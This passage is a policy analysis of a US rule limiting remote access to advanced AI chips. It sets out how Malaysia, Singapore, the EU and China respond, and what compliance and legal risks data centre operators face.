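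According to the same report, Nvidia required its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services. That is just under the 50% test that BIS now says is in its 2023 rule, perhaps not by coincidence, though Nvidia's cap covered all Chinese customers together. The cap was also far looser than the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. An operator with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's cap, about 65 times the 757 that fit under the threshold.

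The Malaysian government has chosen to comply. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said two days after the US announcement that data centres should follow the new rules. He planned to inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington had officially communicated them. But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that he was also asking what the rules meant for services to third parties, which is the main question for anyone who rents out chips.

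Malaysia may not know enough about operators' customers by 17 February, when existing operators above the US threshold need their licences. Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules would cover only chips subject to US controls, and a separate bill on data centres is due in Parliament in 2027. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that companies which only house servers may not know who uses them. He recommended a secure reporting channel. Malaysia could start by asking each operator for its total for covered companies, which would identify the sites that need attention without naming customers.

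Singapore has kept more distance from US law. Its government said in February 2025 that it had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take them into account, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated after the November rule that Singapore does not enforce foreign controls. He also offered to facilitate US checks and said of the chips in local data centres that the government knew "exactly how they are deployed" (The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

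Singapore acts when someone breaks its own laws. Its Megaspeed investigation concerned possible false declarations about servers, and Alice Huang, the company's former head, received a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information. Laws against false statements can be used to pursue smugglers, who usually have to lie on a customs form. They are much less useful against an operator that openly rents 2,000 H100s to a Shanghai company, because that operator has not deceived anyone in Singapore, even though it might need a US licence.

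US rules also treat companies there unequally. Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the National University of Singapore, observed in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that two companies in the same building could face different rules because of where they are headquartered. An honest local operator has reason to resent the exemption for American operators, and a government that wants its cooperation should offer it a way to get the same treatment.

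### The threat to host governments

The Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that "tolerate evasion". In its summary of the rule, the bureau does not explain how it will distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that lacks the information to stop it. Malaysia's government could lack that information. Johari asked the United States for a list of the local companies importing the affected chips so that his government could monitor them, according to Lowyat.NET's *Anwar: Malaysia Won’t Accept US Chip Curbs On Non-American Investments*.

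The threat has force because Malaysia's exports to the United States were worth RM233 billion in 2025, according to the same report. But China is Malaysia's largest trading partner, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he would not accept US restrictions that stop Chinese companies from investing in semiconductor manufacturing in Malaysia. A trade agreement between Malaysia and the United States has an article on aligning export controls, and an opposition member asked whether it could draw Malaysia into Washington's disputes with Beijing, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

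By late November the threat, or the Nvidia scandal that preceded it, had produced some results. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reported that Malaysia had promised to tell data centre operators not to host or serve companies that the United States had blacklisted. A ban on listed companies is easy to enforce but does not cover the many Chinese tenants that are not listed. To get more than this, BIS could send a host government specific evidence about an operator and judge the government by how it responds. Punishing a government for rentals it could not have known about would give other governments little reason to start collecting records.

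### When one country forbids compliance with another

An operator that faces several sets of restrictions can usually follow the strictest. This does not work if a country penalises companies for obeying another country's law.

The European Union's Blocking Statute forbids EU companies to comply with certain listed US sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The EAR's chip controls are not on the list, so a Dutch operator can cite them when it refuses service to a company they cover. But if it refused an Iranian customer and cited the listed sanctions instead, it could breach EU law. The EU's own export controls cover software and technology made available online to people outside the Union, but they contain no general limit on renting out computing power.

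China is the more serious case. Its Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Neither ministry announced a specific measure, but China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions already forbids organisations to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies and lets those companies sue.

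It is uncertain whether a Chinese court would apply that law to the remote access rule. An operator with staff or assets in China faces the greatest risk. Suppose the Japanese operator refuses Tenant B's order for 300 more H100s, and B's Shanghai parent sues the operator's Shanghai office. The operator would have a better defence if its records showed that it had refused only the amount US law required, offered B any chips still available below the threshold, and been willing to apply for a licence for the rest. If it had turned away every Chinese customer to be safe, it would have satisfied BIS but would find it much harder to deny that it had discriminated.
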